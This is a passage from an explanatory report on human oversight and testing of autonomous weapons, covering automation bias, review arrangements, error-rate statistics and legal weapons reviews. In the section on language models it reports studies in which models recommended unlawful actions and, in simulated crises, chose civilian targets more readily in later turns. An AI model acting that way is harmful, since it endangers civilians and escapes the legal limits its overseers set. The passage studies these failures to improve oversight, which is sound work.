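People can also fail when they make the decisions themselves. On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, killing 290 people (Los Angeles Times, *Pentagon Admits Error in Downing Iranian Jet, Clears Captain, Crew*). The ship carried Aegis, a radar and weapons system with automatic modes much like the Patriot's. According to *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024), the Army preferred to let the Patriot run automatically, while the Navy had several qualified sailors identify each aircraft and taught them that the equipment could fail.

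The US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988) reports that the ship was fighting Iranian gunboats when an aircraft took off from a joint civilian and military airfield. It flew towards the ship and did not answer repeated warnings. A sailor picked up a signal associated with Iranian F-14 fighters. The signal may have come from another aircraft, because the equipment stayed pointed at the airfield until someone moved it by hand. One officer suggested that the approaching aircraft might be a commercial flight. The captain, Will Rogers, had less than five minutes to decide whether to fire.

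Within about half a minute of Rogers's decision to fire, a sailor reported that the aircraft was descending, as an attacker might. The ship's data correctly showed it climbing. The investigators could not explain the discrepancy, but *The Fog of War*, a later account from the Naval History and Heritage Command, offers an answer. In that account, Rogers asked about the contact by its track number, 4474. By then the computer had given the airliner a different number and reassigned 4474 to a US Navy jet over the Gulf, so the sailor was correctly reporting that jet's descent.

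If the historians are right, the system's design was partly to blame, along with the crew. A computer that can reassign a track number during an engagement should make the change impossible to miss. The chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff doubted that the altitude error was decisive, given how little time Rogers had, but he recommended considering a display that showed whether a contact was climbing or descending.

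Aegis measured the aircraft's position and altitude, and people had to work out the rest. According to the official investigation, nobody had ever advertised Aegis as able to identify a type of aircraft. This contradicts Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, who write that Aegis had identified the aircraft as civilian and that the crew failed to recognise this. Their account would make the case a warning against distrusting machines.

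The captain of a nearby ship, USS Sides, concluded that the aircraft was an airliner because it was climbing steadily and giving off none of the electronic emissions typical of an F-14. He did not pass on his assessment because he assumed that the Vincennes's better radar gave its crew a clearer picture. Rogers had the authority to hold fire, but he had too little time and did not hear the independent opinion that might have changed his mind.

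### Experiments on automation bias

Accidents show how oversight can fail, but not how often. In the classic experiment, reported in *Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999), 80 students used a basic flight simulator. Half had a computer aid that monitored the instruments and recommended actions. The aid was highly but not perfectly reliable, and everyone could read the instruments for themselves. Students with the aid missed about 41% of the problems it failed to announce, while students with only the instruments missed about 3%. When the aid recommended something the instruments contradicted, the students using it followed the recommendation about 65% of the time.

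*Automation: Decision Aid or Decision Maker?* compared performance on the same events with and without an aid, and found modestly better results with the aid on the events where it worked. A tool can therefore improve average performance while making people much worse at noticing its failures. In another experiment, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found that teaching people about automation bias made them less likely to follow wrong advice, but no better at noticing what the machine had missed. A reviewer who sees only the targets that software proposes has the same difficulty noticing an ambulance that the software never marked on the map.

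Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, gave a military identification task to 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own side or the enemy. They then received advice described as coming from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. Those who knew least about AI changed their answers after AI advice about 20% of the time. The rate peaked at about 25% among people with a little more background and fell to 16% among those with the most.

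This suggests that a short introduction to AI could leave officers more trusting of it than no introduction would. But the differences are small, and few participants had much expertise. Switching also isn't necessarily a mistake, because the advice was sometimes right. In the practice rounds, participants identified only about 53% of the aircraft correctly, compared with 50% expected from guessing, so many had good reason to want help.

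Kahn and colleagues ran the same experiment in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 civilians of similar age and education from the earlier survey. They looked for automation bias in the easier rounds, where the picture contained enough information to find the right answer. When the AI's advice was wrong, the cadets switched to it an estimated 8.3% of the time, compared with 18.2% for the civilians, after adjustment for practice scores, age and other differences.

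The result is encouraging, but an army shouldn't treat 8% as its officers' error rate. The cadets were volunteers doing a 12-minute survey. The experimenters also made the advice right or wrong at random, whereas earlier research that the paper cites found more automation bias when a system was consistently accurate. An officer who has watched software get 500 targets right may be less alert than a cadet who has just started using it.

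The cadets were also nearly twice as likely to switch when the experimenters described the adviser as extensively tested (8.5% compared with 4.6%). Kahn and colleagues take this as a sign of well-calibrated trust. Trusting a tested system more is sensible, but in this experiment the description had no bearing on whether the advice was right. A supplier's unsupported assurance might have the same effect on an officer.

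The paper reports that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of trials with an AI adviser, and calls this algorithm aversion. The figure probably exaggerates their distrust because, judging by the number of trials, it seems to include cases where people had already given the right answer and had nothing to change.

Research outside the military gives some reason to expect less automation bias from professionals. The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) reports that nine of the studies it collected found automation bias and four did not. The evidence of bias was much weaker when experts did tasks from their own jobs than when paid online participants did unfamiliar ones. This may not hold for targeting officers, even though they are experts, because the Patriot crews were also trained and had about a minute to decide.

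### Approving, vetoing and authorising in advance

An army can have a person approve each target, let a person veto attacks that will otherwise go ahead, or have a person authorise a class of targets before launch.

| Arrangement | Speed | Workload | If the person is distracted | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approve each target | The attack waits for an answer | Grows with every proposal | No attack | Approving out of habit |
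| Supervise with a veto | Close to machine speed | Long quiet periods, then several decisions at once | The attack goes ahead | Noticing too late |
| Authorise a class in advance | No wait after launch | Concentrated before launch | No difference after launch | Missing what has changed since |

Requiring a person to approve each target takes the most staff. If weapons identify 60 targets an hour and each needs ten minutes of review, ten people must review continuously. Giving a supervisor a veto can take fewer staff because one person can watch several weapons. But if six drones find targets at the same time and each gives 30 seconds' warning before attacking, the supervisor has only five seconds for each.

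When nobody answers, a proposed attack waits under approval but goes ahead under a veto. Suppose the person is distracted or out of contact for 5% of 1,000 proposed attacks, and 10% of all the proposed attacks are wrongful. Under a veto, 50 attacks would go ahead without review, and about five of them would be wrongful.

People are also bad at supervision. Major General Michael Vane, who asked Hawley's laboratory to examine the Patriot shootdowns, described it as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley doubts that anyone can stay alert for that long. Shorter shifts help with fatigue, but supervisors' skills still fade because the machine does the routine work.

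If a commander and a lawyer authorise targets in advance, they can spend a day deciding which types of radar a weapon may attack. They may judge better than an operator who has a minute to decide and may panic. However, a bad decision then affects every engagement it covers, and nobody reconsiders it when the weapon finds a radar beside a clinic.

Against a salvo of missiles, the only practical options are a veto or advance authorisation, and Hawley accepts that a supervisor who interferes too much could let missiles through. There is little excuse for not approving each attack individually when the target is a building that will still be there tomorrow. Targets that may escape, such as a moving launcher, are more difficult. If letting the target escape is tolerable, the weapon should hold fire when the supervisor doesn't answer.

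### Control at the moment of attack

States disagree about whether a person must be in control at the moment of attack or can do enough beforehand. Directive 3000.09 requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". American officials have explained that the appropriate level varies with the weapon and the situation, and that a person can exercise judgement without manually controlling the weapon. Many other states and campaigners want meaningful human control, under which people must understand, direct and be able to stop a weapon's use of force. In its November statement *Autonomous weapons* (2026), the ICRC urged states to act now to preserve meaningful human control.

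One argument for human control at the moment of attack is that nobody can see what the weapon is about to hit until then, and this may have changed since launch. Earlier control has a precedent, because armies already accept it when they fire missiles that nobody can call back. A last-second check may also be worse than careful planning, as the Tornado case suggests, where the crew had a minute to decide.

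Whether a person must be able to intervene after activating a weapon should depend on what could change in the meantime, and whether the person could notice and act in time. A ship's anti-missile gun leaves no time to intervene, so it is enough for a person to switch it to automatic beforehand. A drone that searches a town for two hours may come across a wedding, a surrender or an aid convoy, so its operator should still be able to intervene. Armies will be tempted to claim that nothing important could change, so they should have to show this for each kind of mission.

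Meaningful human control mainly adds two things to the American standard of appropriate judgement: the person must be able to intervene and must understand the weapon. An officer who studies an area carefully and then launches a Harpy may have met the American standard. Many supporters of meaningful control would consider this insufficient, because the officer cannot know which radar the weapon will hit. But control does not guarantee judgement either, so a good rule would require both. The Patriot crew that shot down a British Tornado in 2003 could have held fire, but their training and equipment gave them little reason to think they should.

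The word "meaningful" also rules out an operator who is there for show. Hawley writes that American air-defence systems had to operate under "positive human control" for about 20 years, but nobody clearly defined the term. In his experience, developers and users were satisfied with little more than "a warm body at the system's control station". "Meaningful" could come to mean as little unless states specify what the operator must know, how much time they must have and what they must be able to stop.

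Requiring meaningful human control does not settle the dispute over when a person must exercise it. The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed in 2018 that a system is under such control if it meets two conditions. It must respond to the relevant human reasons, and at least one person involved in its design or use must understand the system and their own responsibility for it. Good design and planning could meet both conditions without anyone watching the strike.

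### Reviewing 1,000 proposed targets

Suppose software proposes 1,000 targets, of which 100 are wrong. A hurried reviewer who catches 10% of the errors leaves 90. A careful reviewer who catches 60% leaves 40, but also rejects 45 of the 900 correct targets (5%).

The hurried review takes under six hours at 20 seconds each, the time that one of +972's sources gave for Lavender, though Kahn and colleagues think that figure was probably wrong. At ten minutes each, the careful review takes 167 hours, or about 21 eight-hour shifts. The extra 161 hours prevent 50 more wrongful engagements, which works out to just over three hours and 0.9 lost targets for each one prevented. If a wrongful engagement is 20 times as bad as a right one is good, the careful review is plainly worthwhile, because three hours of an officer's time matters little compared with a life.

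An army that doesn't have 167 hours could add reviewers or attack fewer targets. In the six hours that the hurried review takes, one careful reviewer could examine about 33 targets. Limiting attacks to the number that people can examine would be a serious restriction in a large war, but without that limit, reviewers have to speed up whenever the software produces targets faster.

Reviewers could instead spend most of their time on the weakest matches. Suppose that 60 of the 100 errors are among the 300 targets with the lowest confidence scores. Spending ten minutes on each of those targets and 20 seconds on each of the other 700 would take about 54 hours and catch 40 errors. This is much more efficient than reviewing every target carefully, but reviewers would miss 36 of the 40 errors among the higher-scoring targets. Those are likely to include the software's systematic mistakes, so some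 high-scoring targets should get a full review too.

### When a second check adds little

If two reviewers each independently catch 60% of 100 errors, they miss only 16. But they may not be independent. Suppose 30 of the errors cannot be detected from the file, for example because a suspect gave his phone to his brother and the database still lists it as the suspect's. The first reviewer then catches 60 of the 70 detectable errors. An equally good second reviewer catches about nine of the remaining ten, leaving 31 errors in total, and a third catches about one more. Someone watching the house could find errors that the reviewers cannot find in the file.

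The same limit applies to a person checking a machine when both use the same data. According to The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004), operators at two Patriot batteries and a command centre all mistook the F/A-18 for an incoming missile before it was shot down. Their agreement looked like confirmation, but one false track can mislead everyone watching connected systems. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick likewise found that two-person crews made automation errors as often as people working alone.

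A second reviewer is still useful against simple carelessness, since two tired people may not overlook the same thing. This works better if the reviewers use different sources and neither sees the other's answer first. It also depends on them speaking up, which the captain of the Sides did not do.

### How to tell whether oversight works

The most direct test is to plant false targets among the real proposals and count how many the reviewers refuse. Airport security software similarly inserts images of weapons into X-rays of luggage. A technical lock must prevent any weapon from attacking a planted target. If reviewers refuse 30 of 50 planted targets, their estimated catch rate is 60%, but with so few tests the true rate could be roughly 45% to 75%.

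The planted errors need to resemble the system's real ones to test whether the reviewer can do the job. One example is a civilian truck mistaken for a military one because the enemy uses the same model. Spotting an obvious error, such as a school labelled as a tank factory, shows only that the reviewer is paying attention. Planting too many errors also distorts the result, because people search harder when they expect to find something.

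Refusal rates are easier to collect, and they set an upper limit on how many errors reviewers catch. If 100 of 1,000 proposals are wrong and the reviewers refuse only ten, they have caught at most 10% of the errors. A high refusal rate doesn't show that reviewers are catching most of the errors. The careful reviewer in the example refuses 105 proposals, 60 of them wrong, while someone who refused 105 at random would catch only about ten or eleven errors. A sudden fall in refusals after a change of commander, or after an officer is passed over for promotion, deserves investigation.

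Time per decision shows which reviews were too short for the reviewer to have examined the evidence. If opening the video takes 30 seconds and most approvals take 20, reviewers aren't watching it before most approvals. The average can mislead, since a few long reviews may hide hundreds of short ones, and a long review may only mean that the reviewer stepped away. Comparing the time spent on clear and ambiguous cases is more informative, because a reviewer who spends the same time on both is probably not weighing the evidence.

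The best evidence comes from recording the person's own answer and reasons before showing them the machine's, as Kahn and colleagues did with the cadets' identifications. Suppose an officer and the software initially disagree on 200 test cases with known answers, and the software is right in 150 of them. An officer who always switches to the software's answer is right 150 times, and one who never switches is right only 50 times. An officer who accepts 90% of the software's correct answers and rejects 80% of its wrong ones is right 175 times, which is better than either the software or the officer alone. A refusal rate could not show this, because it does not record what the officer would have decided without the software.

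Judging a target without first seeing the software's answer takes longer, and it is impossible when the person can't search the data without the software's help. An army that doesn't have time to do this for every target could hide the software's answer on one proposed target in 20, picked at random, and compare the officers' reasons with what it learned from the strike or later intelligence.

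## Testing whether the error rate is low enough

A limit on a weapon's error rate protects people only if someone can tell whether the weapon meets it. If a supplier truthfully reports that a weapon made no mistakes in testing, how much this proves depends on how many trials there were and how closely they resembled the war in which the army will use the weapon.

### What a run without mistakes proves

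Suppose a drone built to find rocket launchers flies past 100 civilian trucks and correctly ignores all of them. This is weak evidence that it never makes a mistake, because a drone that misidentifies one truck in 50 would still have about a 13% chance of ignoring all 100.

Let p be the chance of an error in each trial. If the trials are independent, the chance of no errors in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. By convention, statisticians rule out any value of p that would give a clean run less than 5% of the time. The largest value they can't rule out satisfies:

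(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so:

p ≈ 3/n

Under the rule of three, the error rate could still be as high as about 3% after 100 clean trials, meaning trials without an error. Testers need about 3,000 clean trials to show a rate below one in 1,000, and about 30,000 to show a rate below one in 10,000. Even then, a weapon with an error rate exactly at the limit would pass one time in 20. To reduce that to one time in 100, testers would need about 4,600 clean trials instead of 3,000.

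A single error raises the upper bound on the error rate from 3/n to about 4.7/n. If a drone makes one error in 3,000 trials, the test therefore shows only that its error rate is below about one in 630. But a test that allows no errors will sometimes reject a good weapon because of bad luck. A longer test that allows one or two errors can reject fewer good weapons without passing more bad ones.

| Errors allowed | Trials to show a rate below 1 in 1,000 | Trials to show a rate below 1 in 10,000 | Chance that a weapon ten times better than the limit passes |
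|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3,000 | 30,000 | 74% |
| 1 | 4,750 | 47,500 | 92% |
| 2 | 6,300 | 63,000 | 97% |

A commander calculating the expected number of mistakes on a mission should use the upper bound on the error rate, not the observed rate. After 3,000 trials without a mistake, the observed rate is zero, which would make any mission look safe.

### Comparing the machine with people

If the standard is that a weapon must do better than soldiers, testers have to measure both. Suppose the machine errs 1% of the time and soldiers err 2% of the time. The number of trials that each needs is roughly:

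n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The 1.96 sets the significance level at 5%, so if the machine and the soldiers were equally good, testers would wrongly report a difference 5% of the time. The 0.84 sets the power, the chance of detecting the difference if it is real, at 80%. With error rates of 0.01 and 0.02, n is about 2,300 trials each for the machine and the soldiers. If both rates were ten times lower, each would need about 23,500.

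Testing the machine and the soldiers on the same scenes can reduce the number of scenes needed. About 800 are enough if every scene that fools the machine also fools the soldiers, but using the same scenes doesn't reduce the number if their mistakes are unrelated.

To measure a human baseline, testers would take soldiers who normally do the job, give them the sensor pictures and time they would have in the field, and ask them to decide whether to fire. The testers must know the right answer for every scene. Some soldiers should be tired. Most scenes should contain nothing to attack, because people who expect a target in every picture tend to find one. Another group should do the task with the machine's advice, because the best alternative to an autonomous weapon may be a person assisted by a machine.

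Few such baselines exist. Kahn and colleagues say there is limited evidence on how militaries interact with AI. If each of their 236 West Point cadets made ten decisions, that would provide 2,360 trials, although one person's answers are not fully independent. A realistic test with trained crews would cost more, but not prohibitively so. If a crew can make 20 careful decisions a day, 2,300 decisions would take 115 crew-days.

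Cost is therefore probably not the main obstacle. Armies have little reason to publish how often their own soldiers shoot the wrong people, and combat records can't show this when nobody establishes who died. Exercises are also imperfect evidence because participants know that no one will be killed. Until somebody measures the soldiers' error rate, the claim that a weapon makes fewer mistakes than they do rests partly on a guess about that rate.

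### Why real trials prove less than the formula suggests

The rule of three assumes independent trials, but 100 trucks filmed on the same road on the same morning share the same light, dust and background. Suppose testers run 3,000 trials as 100 passes at each of 30 sites. If the correlation between results at the same site is 0.1, a standard correction divides the number of trials by 1 + 99 × 0.1, or 10.9. The 3,000 trials then count as only about 275 independent ones, and a run with no errors shows only that the error rate is below about 1.1%.

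Testers also see too few of the cases that matter most. If 30 of the 3,000 trials involve a surrendering soldier, a perfect score on those 30 shows only that the weapon attacks fewer than about one in ten surrendering soldiers. A weapon that attacked 5% of them would have a 21% chance of getting all 30 right. The same problem arises with wounded soldiers, children and armed police. These people may be rare in a random sample of encounters but common in a particular battle, such as when an enemy unit is collapsing. Testers therefore have to stage each case and report a separate error rate for each.

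An error bound applies only to encounters like those in the test, and an enemy will try to make the real ones different. *Fifty Years of SAR Automatic Target Recognition* (2025), a review of software that recognises targets in radar images, lists deliberately misleading inputs and electronic jamming among the things such software must withstand. Testers can ask a team to play the enemy and record how much effort the team needs to cause repeated mistakes. The result is useful, but it doesn't give an error rate for the war, because the real enemy may be cleverer or have more time.

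### Recognition software in unfamiliar conditions

Recent experiments suggest that changed conditions can matter more than the choice of software. *Beyond Benchmarks* (Alblas, Liezenga and colleagues, 2026) tested a publicly available model on 289 pictures of military vehicles taken from three videos from Ukraine. The model classified 81% correctly in one video, 88% in another and only 45% in the third. The average, about 71%, does not describe its accuracy on any of the videos. The sample is small, and the model had no special training for the task. Some of its errors would also be legally harmless, such as mistaking one type of enemy armoured vehicle for another. But a buyer who had seen only the two better results would have had no warning that accuracy could fall to 45%.

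Alblas and colleagues worked mostly on finding such weaknesses. They note that testers can't check every possible input. They used other AI models to group the test pictures by surroundings and describe each group, to show testers where errors cluster. The descriptions of the groups of military pictures overlapped, and the researchers concluded that the method could not yet replace human testers.

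In *Comparative Study of Out-of-the-Box Technology for Automatic Target Detection and Recognition*, Liezenga, Nijskens and colleagues (2026) tested eight families of detectors on 3,316 frames of military footage from France and Norway. The footage was unpublished, so the software could not have trained on it. The best detector reached an average precision of about 30%. This score combines how many objects the software finds with how many of its detections are right. On a stricter version of the score, no detector exceeded 10% for small objects seen from the air.

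These scores don't mean that 70% of detections were wrong, because the detectors lost some marks for outlines that left out a tank's gun barrel, which would hardly matter in practice. The detectors had also learned mostly from civilian pictures, and Liezenga and colleagues conclude that training on military data is still crucial. But the task was easier than the one a weapon would face. Military and civilian vehicles counted as a single class, so the software didn't have to tell them apart, a distinction on which a lawful attack depends.

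The footage also has a flaw that weapons testers should avoid. All the aerial pictures came from France and all the ground-level ones from Norway, so a difference in results between the two could be due to the viewing angle, the country or the snow.

Civilian research supports this. Silva and Remer (2026), in *A Benchmark for Vehicle Attribute Classification in Cross-Domain Surveillance Scenarios*, compared four types of model on 84,835 vehicle images from Brazil and found that switching to a different kind of footage mattered more than switching models. In *SULAND v2* (2026), a study of landmine-detection software, the detectors ranked differently in new surroundings, and larger models were not consistently better. The system that performs best in tests on familiar ground may therefore be the wrong one for an army to buy.

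### Language models in military decisions

Armies are considering language models mainly for planning and decision support, a different role from that of the recognition software in a drone. A bad recommendation could still lead to a wrongful attack.

*WARBENCH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on 136 scenarios based on conflicts since 1945, with legal problems such as human shields and protected buildings. The best model, Claude Opus 4.6, made lawful recommendations in 92.0% of the situations where the law limited its choices. Three small models that could run on a laptop did so in 31.0% to 38.5%. Most violations seemed to happen because a model had not identified that a legal rule applied.

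Newer models have since replaced the leading ones, so the scores are already out of date. Another problem is that the three language models that marked the answers, using checklists written by military lawyers, were among the nine models tested. The number of scenarios is a more lasting limitation, because even a perfect result on 136 independent scenarios would only show a violation rate below about 2.2% per scenario. *ARMOR 2025* (2026) has 519 questions drawn from American military rules, and its tests of 21 models found large differences between them. A perfect score there would lower the bound to about 0.6%, still nearly six times a limit of one in 1,000.

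Tests that ask single questions can also miss behaviour that develops over time. Drinkall (2025), in *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, ran 90 simulated crises with three older models, and all three chose civilian targets. One selected an average of 0.90 civilian strikes per simulation and another 3.47. An index of the civilian casualties the models were willing to cause rose from 16.5 in the early turns to 27.7 in the late ones, so a test that ended after the first few turns would have underestimated that willingness.

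### What simulation can replace

Simulation can provide thousands of trials. It works well for checking the weapon's logic, such as whether it turns back at the edge of its area, stops after its permitted number of strikes and aborts when ordered. It can also show the weapon a child running in front of a vehicle from 500 angles, which would be unsafe to stage with a real child.

Simulation can't by itself establish the error rate in the field. A million simulated encounters without a mistake show that the error rate in the simulator is below about three in a million. The rate in the field could be higher, because the camera may have a dirty lens or the road may have a kind of lorry that no one thought to model. Several unrelated faults contributed to the Patriot shootdown of a British Tornado in 2003, and a simulation's designers would probably not have thought to combine them.

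The army can check a simulator by recreating real encounters in it and comparing the results. Errors are too rare to compare directly, so the testers should also compare the software's confidence scores. If the software gives a real truck at dusk a 70% chance of being a launcher but gives its simulated copy 20%, the simulator is making the weapon look too safe. Agreement on ordinary trucks wouldn't prove that the simulator simulates surrendering soldiers accurately.

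As a step between simulation and live firing, the army can fly the real weapon without its warhead and record each time it would have attacked. This tests the weapon with real sensors, weather and traffic, without destroying a munition on each run. Actors can stage surrenders in front of the drone, but they can imitate wounded soldiers less convincingly. They also know the drone is harmless, so they may behave more calmly than people in a real attack.

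### Retesting after an update

Test results apply only to the software version tested. An update that improves one kind of performance can leave another unchanged or make it worse.

van Woerden, Burghouts and colleagues (2025), in *Occlusion Robustness of CLIP for Military Vehicle Classification*, retrained the final stage of a model on pictures of 18 types of military vehicle. Its accuracy on clear pictures rose from 55.6% to 88.0%, but its robustness score in artificial snow fell from 54.0% to 36.0%. That score is the average accuracy across all levels of snow, divided by the accuracy on clear pictures. Multiplying the two figures gives an average accuracy in snow of about 30% before retraining and 32% after. The update therefore didn't make the model worse in snow overall, but almost all of the improvement disappeared there. The heaviest snow covered the whole picture, so neither average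 could have been high. Someone who repeated only the clear-picture test would have reported a large improvement and missed this.

Liezenga and colleagues found a trade-off when they retrained their best detector on civilian drone footage. Its average precision rose from 18.7% to 25.8% on aerial pictures but fell from 29.7% to 21.9% on pictures taken from the ground.

Even compressing software to fit on cheaper hardware can change its behaviour. When Li and colleagues compressed one of their small language models, its legal compliance fell from 31.0% to 7.5%. The army should therefore test the exact version it will use, on the hardware that will run it.

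Repeating thousands of flights after every update would be slow, and an army at war may need an update quickly because the enemy has changed tactics. Replaying old recordings through the new software takes little effort and catches many faults. But engineers who have seen the recordings may have tuned the software to them, so testers should keep some recordings secret and add new flights. A map correction may need only the replay, but any change to how the weapon recognises targets should restart the count of trials.

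Tighter mission limits are a reasonable compromise while the new trials accumulate. After 1,000 trials without an error, the upper bound on the new version's error rate is three in 1,000, which is three times the bound after 3,000 trials. If the commander lets the weapon encounter only a third as many civilian vehicles, the upper bound on expected mistakes stays the same. Tighter limits don't help much in the first days, when there are hardly any trials.

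### The Pentagon's test office

The US Department of Defense, which now also calls itself the Department of War, has official procedures for this kind of testing. Its *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) covers operational tests of autonomous and AI-enabled systems, meaning tests under realistic conditions. But the department's web page *Developmental Test & Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence Enabled Systems* describes the necessary methods and tools as "still emerging".

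The Pentagon has meanwhile been shrinking the office that independently oversees operational testing. The Department of War's *RDT&E Programs (R-1)* (2026), a budget document, requests $112.4 million for operational test and evaluation in the 2027 financial year, two-thirds less than the $336.1 million Congress provided for 2026. Congress decides the final amount.

Staff cuts at the Pentagon's testing office had already begun in May 2025. Its authorised civilian positions fell from 89 to 30 in a month, then rose to 45 by January 2026, according to *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), an audit by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO). The number of weapons programmes the testing office oversaw fell from 265 in 2024 to 173 in 2025. The GAO found that the reorganisation streamlined some processes, but that the remaining staff had more work than they could handle and lacked the expertise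 to oversee some programmes.

The Pentagon says the cuts will save money. The cuts don't prove that any particular weapon is unsafe, and the military services can still run their own tests. But the services also want the weapons, so someone else should check whether 3,000 trials were independent and included the difficult cases. A Senate committee's draft law would give the office more of this work, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). The office would have to ensure that autonomous weapons work as expected "in realistic operational environments against adaptive adversaries", which seems hard to do properly on a third of its budget.

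Outsiders can also see less of the test results. *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (Terrill, 2026) reported that the office removed all its public reports from its website. A letter released by Senator Warren's office (2026) objects that the annual reports were unclassified. Some details of how a weapon fails should stay secret because an enemy could exploit them. Publishing the number of trials, the test conditions and the number of errors would usually reveal much less.

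### A test plan for a drone that attacks rocket launchers

Suppose the authorities have decided that a drone may misidentify at most one in 1,000 of the civilian vehicles it encounters. The supplier's claim should be narrow enough to test, such as that this version of the software wrongly selects fewer than one in 1,000 civilian vehicles for attack in daylight, without snow, over farmland in a named region. Each trial is one vehicle on one flight, however many images the camera takes of that vehicle.

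The drone flies without a warhead. The testers allow two errors, which requires 6,300 independent encounters. Encounters on the same flight are not fully independent because the vehicles share light and weather, so the testers plan a third more, or 8,400, with about 30 on each of 280 flights. This is enough if the correlation within a flight is about 0.01. They can roughly check the correlation by measuring how closely the software's confidence scores move together on the same flight. At four flights a day, the work takes 70 days.

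The difficult cases need separate tests. Lawyers decide before each staged scene whether the drone should hold fire, and only the scenes where it should hold fire count.

| Encounters | Number | Errors allowed | What a pass shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary civilian vehicles | 8,400 | 2 | Fewer than 1 in 1,000 attacked |
| Civilian trucks that resemble the launcher | 630 | 2 | Fewer than 1 in 100 attacked |
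| Crews who are surrendering or wounded | 630 | 2 | Fewer than 1 in 100 attacked |
| Children close to the launcher, using dummies | 630 | 2 | Fewer than 1 in 100 attacked |
| Armed police in their vehicles | 630 | 2 | Fewer than 1 in 100 attacked |

The limits for the difficult cases are looser only because staging 6,300 surrenders would be impractical. A drone with a true error rate of one in 1,000 in each of these four groups would have about a 90% chance of passing all four. Testers could show the same bound with less than half the work by allowing no errors in 300 scenes per group, but that drone would then have only a 30% chance of passing all four.

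The testers fix these numbers before the first flight. They stop early only if a group reaches its third error, because the drone has then failed. They must not add trials after a bad result. If a team started with 3,000 trials and extended the test up to three times, each time by enough to allow one more error, a drone exactly at the limit would pass about 11% of the time instead of 5%. A supplier who fixes the software has to start again, and the final report must list every failed attempt, because a supplier who submitted ten versions, all exactly at the limit, would have a 40% chance of getting at least one through.

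Some results should block fielding even if the totals are good. One is any attack outside the permitted area or after an order to abort. Another is an error that keeps happening. If the drone attacks one water tanker in 8,400 encounters, the total is acceptable, but the testers should show it 60 similar tankers. If it attacks 20 of them, anyone driving such a tanker is in serious danger. The drone should also fail if the team playing the enemy finds an affordable, repeatable way to make it attack civilians.

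A passing result applies only to the conditions stated in the claim, so using the drone in snow or in a town would require new trials. Showing an error rate below one in 10,000 with the same test plan would take 2,800 flights, or nearly two years at four a day, and the software would probably change before the test ended.

This drone could easily pass the traffic test and fail the one with surrendering crews, because software that recognises only launchers cannot detect that the people beside them have raised their hands. If it does, the army should not let it attack on its own in places where crews might surrender. The army could still use the drone to find launchers, with a person looking at the crew before each strike.

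## Reviewing and approving a weapon before it is fielded

After the launcher drone is tested, somebody has to decide whether to reject it, return it to the supplier or accept it for some missions only. States that make this decision formally tend to divide it between lawyers, who determine whether the army could use the weapon lawfully, and senior officials, who decide whether the army should have it. A treaty requires most states to conduct the legal review. The officials' approval is a matter of national policy, and the United States has published the most detailed example.

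### The legal weapons review

In a legal weapons review, a state checks, before fielding a new weapon, whether it could use it lawfully. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires every state that has joined the protocol to determine whether international law would prohibit the weapon's use "in some or all circumstances". The duty begins when the state studies or develops the weapon, and it also applies to a state that only buys one. A buyer shouldn't rely on the seller's review, because the two may have joined different treaties and may expect to fight in different places. The United States has not joined the protocol, but its own policy has required legal reviews since 1974.

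Starting the legal review early saves money and makes it easier for the lawyer to be honest. If a lawyer points out at the design stage that a drone cannot recognise surrender, engineers can add a video link to an operator. If the lawyer first sees the drone after the army has bought 5,000 of them, the same objection could make the whole order unusable, and almost everyone involved will want the lawyer to approve it.

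A 2006 ICRC guide lists questions for reviewers to ask in order. Reviewers first ask whether any treaty or customary rule specifically bans the weapon. A drone that scattered anti-personnel mines would fail this test in most states, but no treaty yet bans autonomous weapons as such. Next they ask whether the weapon would cause superfluous injury or unnecessary suffering, which depends more on the warhead than on the software. They then ask whether the weapon is indiscriminate by nature, meaning an attacker cannot aim it at a specific military objective or cannot limit its effects as the law requires. After that, they ask whether it would do widespread, long-term and severe damage to the natural environment.

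The guide's last question comes from the Martens clause of 1899, which protects people through the principles of humanity and the "dictates of public conscience" in cases that treaties do not cover. Someone who accepts Heyns's dignity argument could raise it here. States disagree about whether the clause can make a weapon unlawful by itself. Britain's reviewers ask the more modest question of whether the law is likely to change in a way that would affect the weapon.

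Throughout, reviewers judge the weapon in its normal or expected use, since soldiers could use almost any weapon unlawfully.

### What autonomy adds to the review

A reviewer can approve a rifle and leave the soldier who fires it to distinguish military targets from civilians and civilian objects. An autonomous weapon makes some of these distinctions itself after launch, so the reviewer must judge how well it will make them in the conditions the army expects. Whether the launcher drone is indiscriminate is therefore partly a statistical question, and the answer covers only the conditions in which testers flew it.

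The traditional test is too easy to pass if the reviewer ignores those conditions, because nearly any guided weapon has some lawful use, such as against a lone tank in a desert. A useful approval would therefore apply only to a named software version, named types of target and terrain, and a maximum search time. Commanders also need these conditions when they set mission limits.

It also helps to go through the attacker's legal duties one at a time and ask who or what will perform each of them.

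| Duty | Who or what performs it | What the reviewer needs to see |
|---|---|---|
| Establish that the vehicle is a launcher | The drone's software | Error rates for ordinary vehicles and for lookalikes |
| Spare a crew that surrenders | Nobody, once the drone is searching alone | A rule confining it to missions where a person watches the crew |
| Weigh the harm to people nearby | The commander, before launch | Recent information about the area, and a way to exclude places near homes |
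| Call off the attack when the facts change | The operator, while the link works | Tests of the abort command and of what the drone does without a link |

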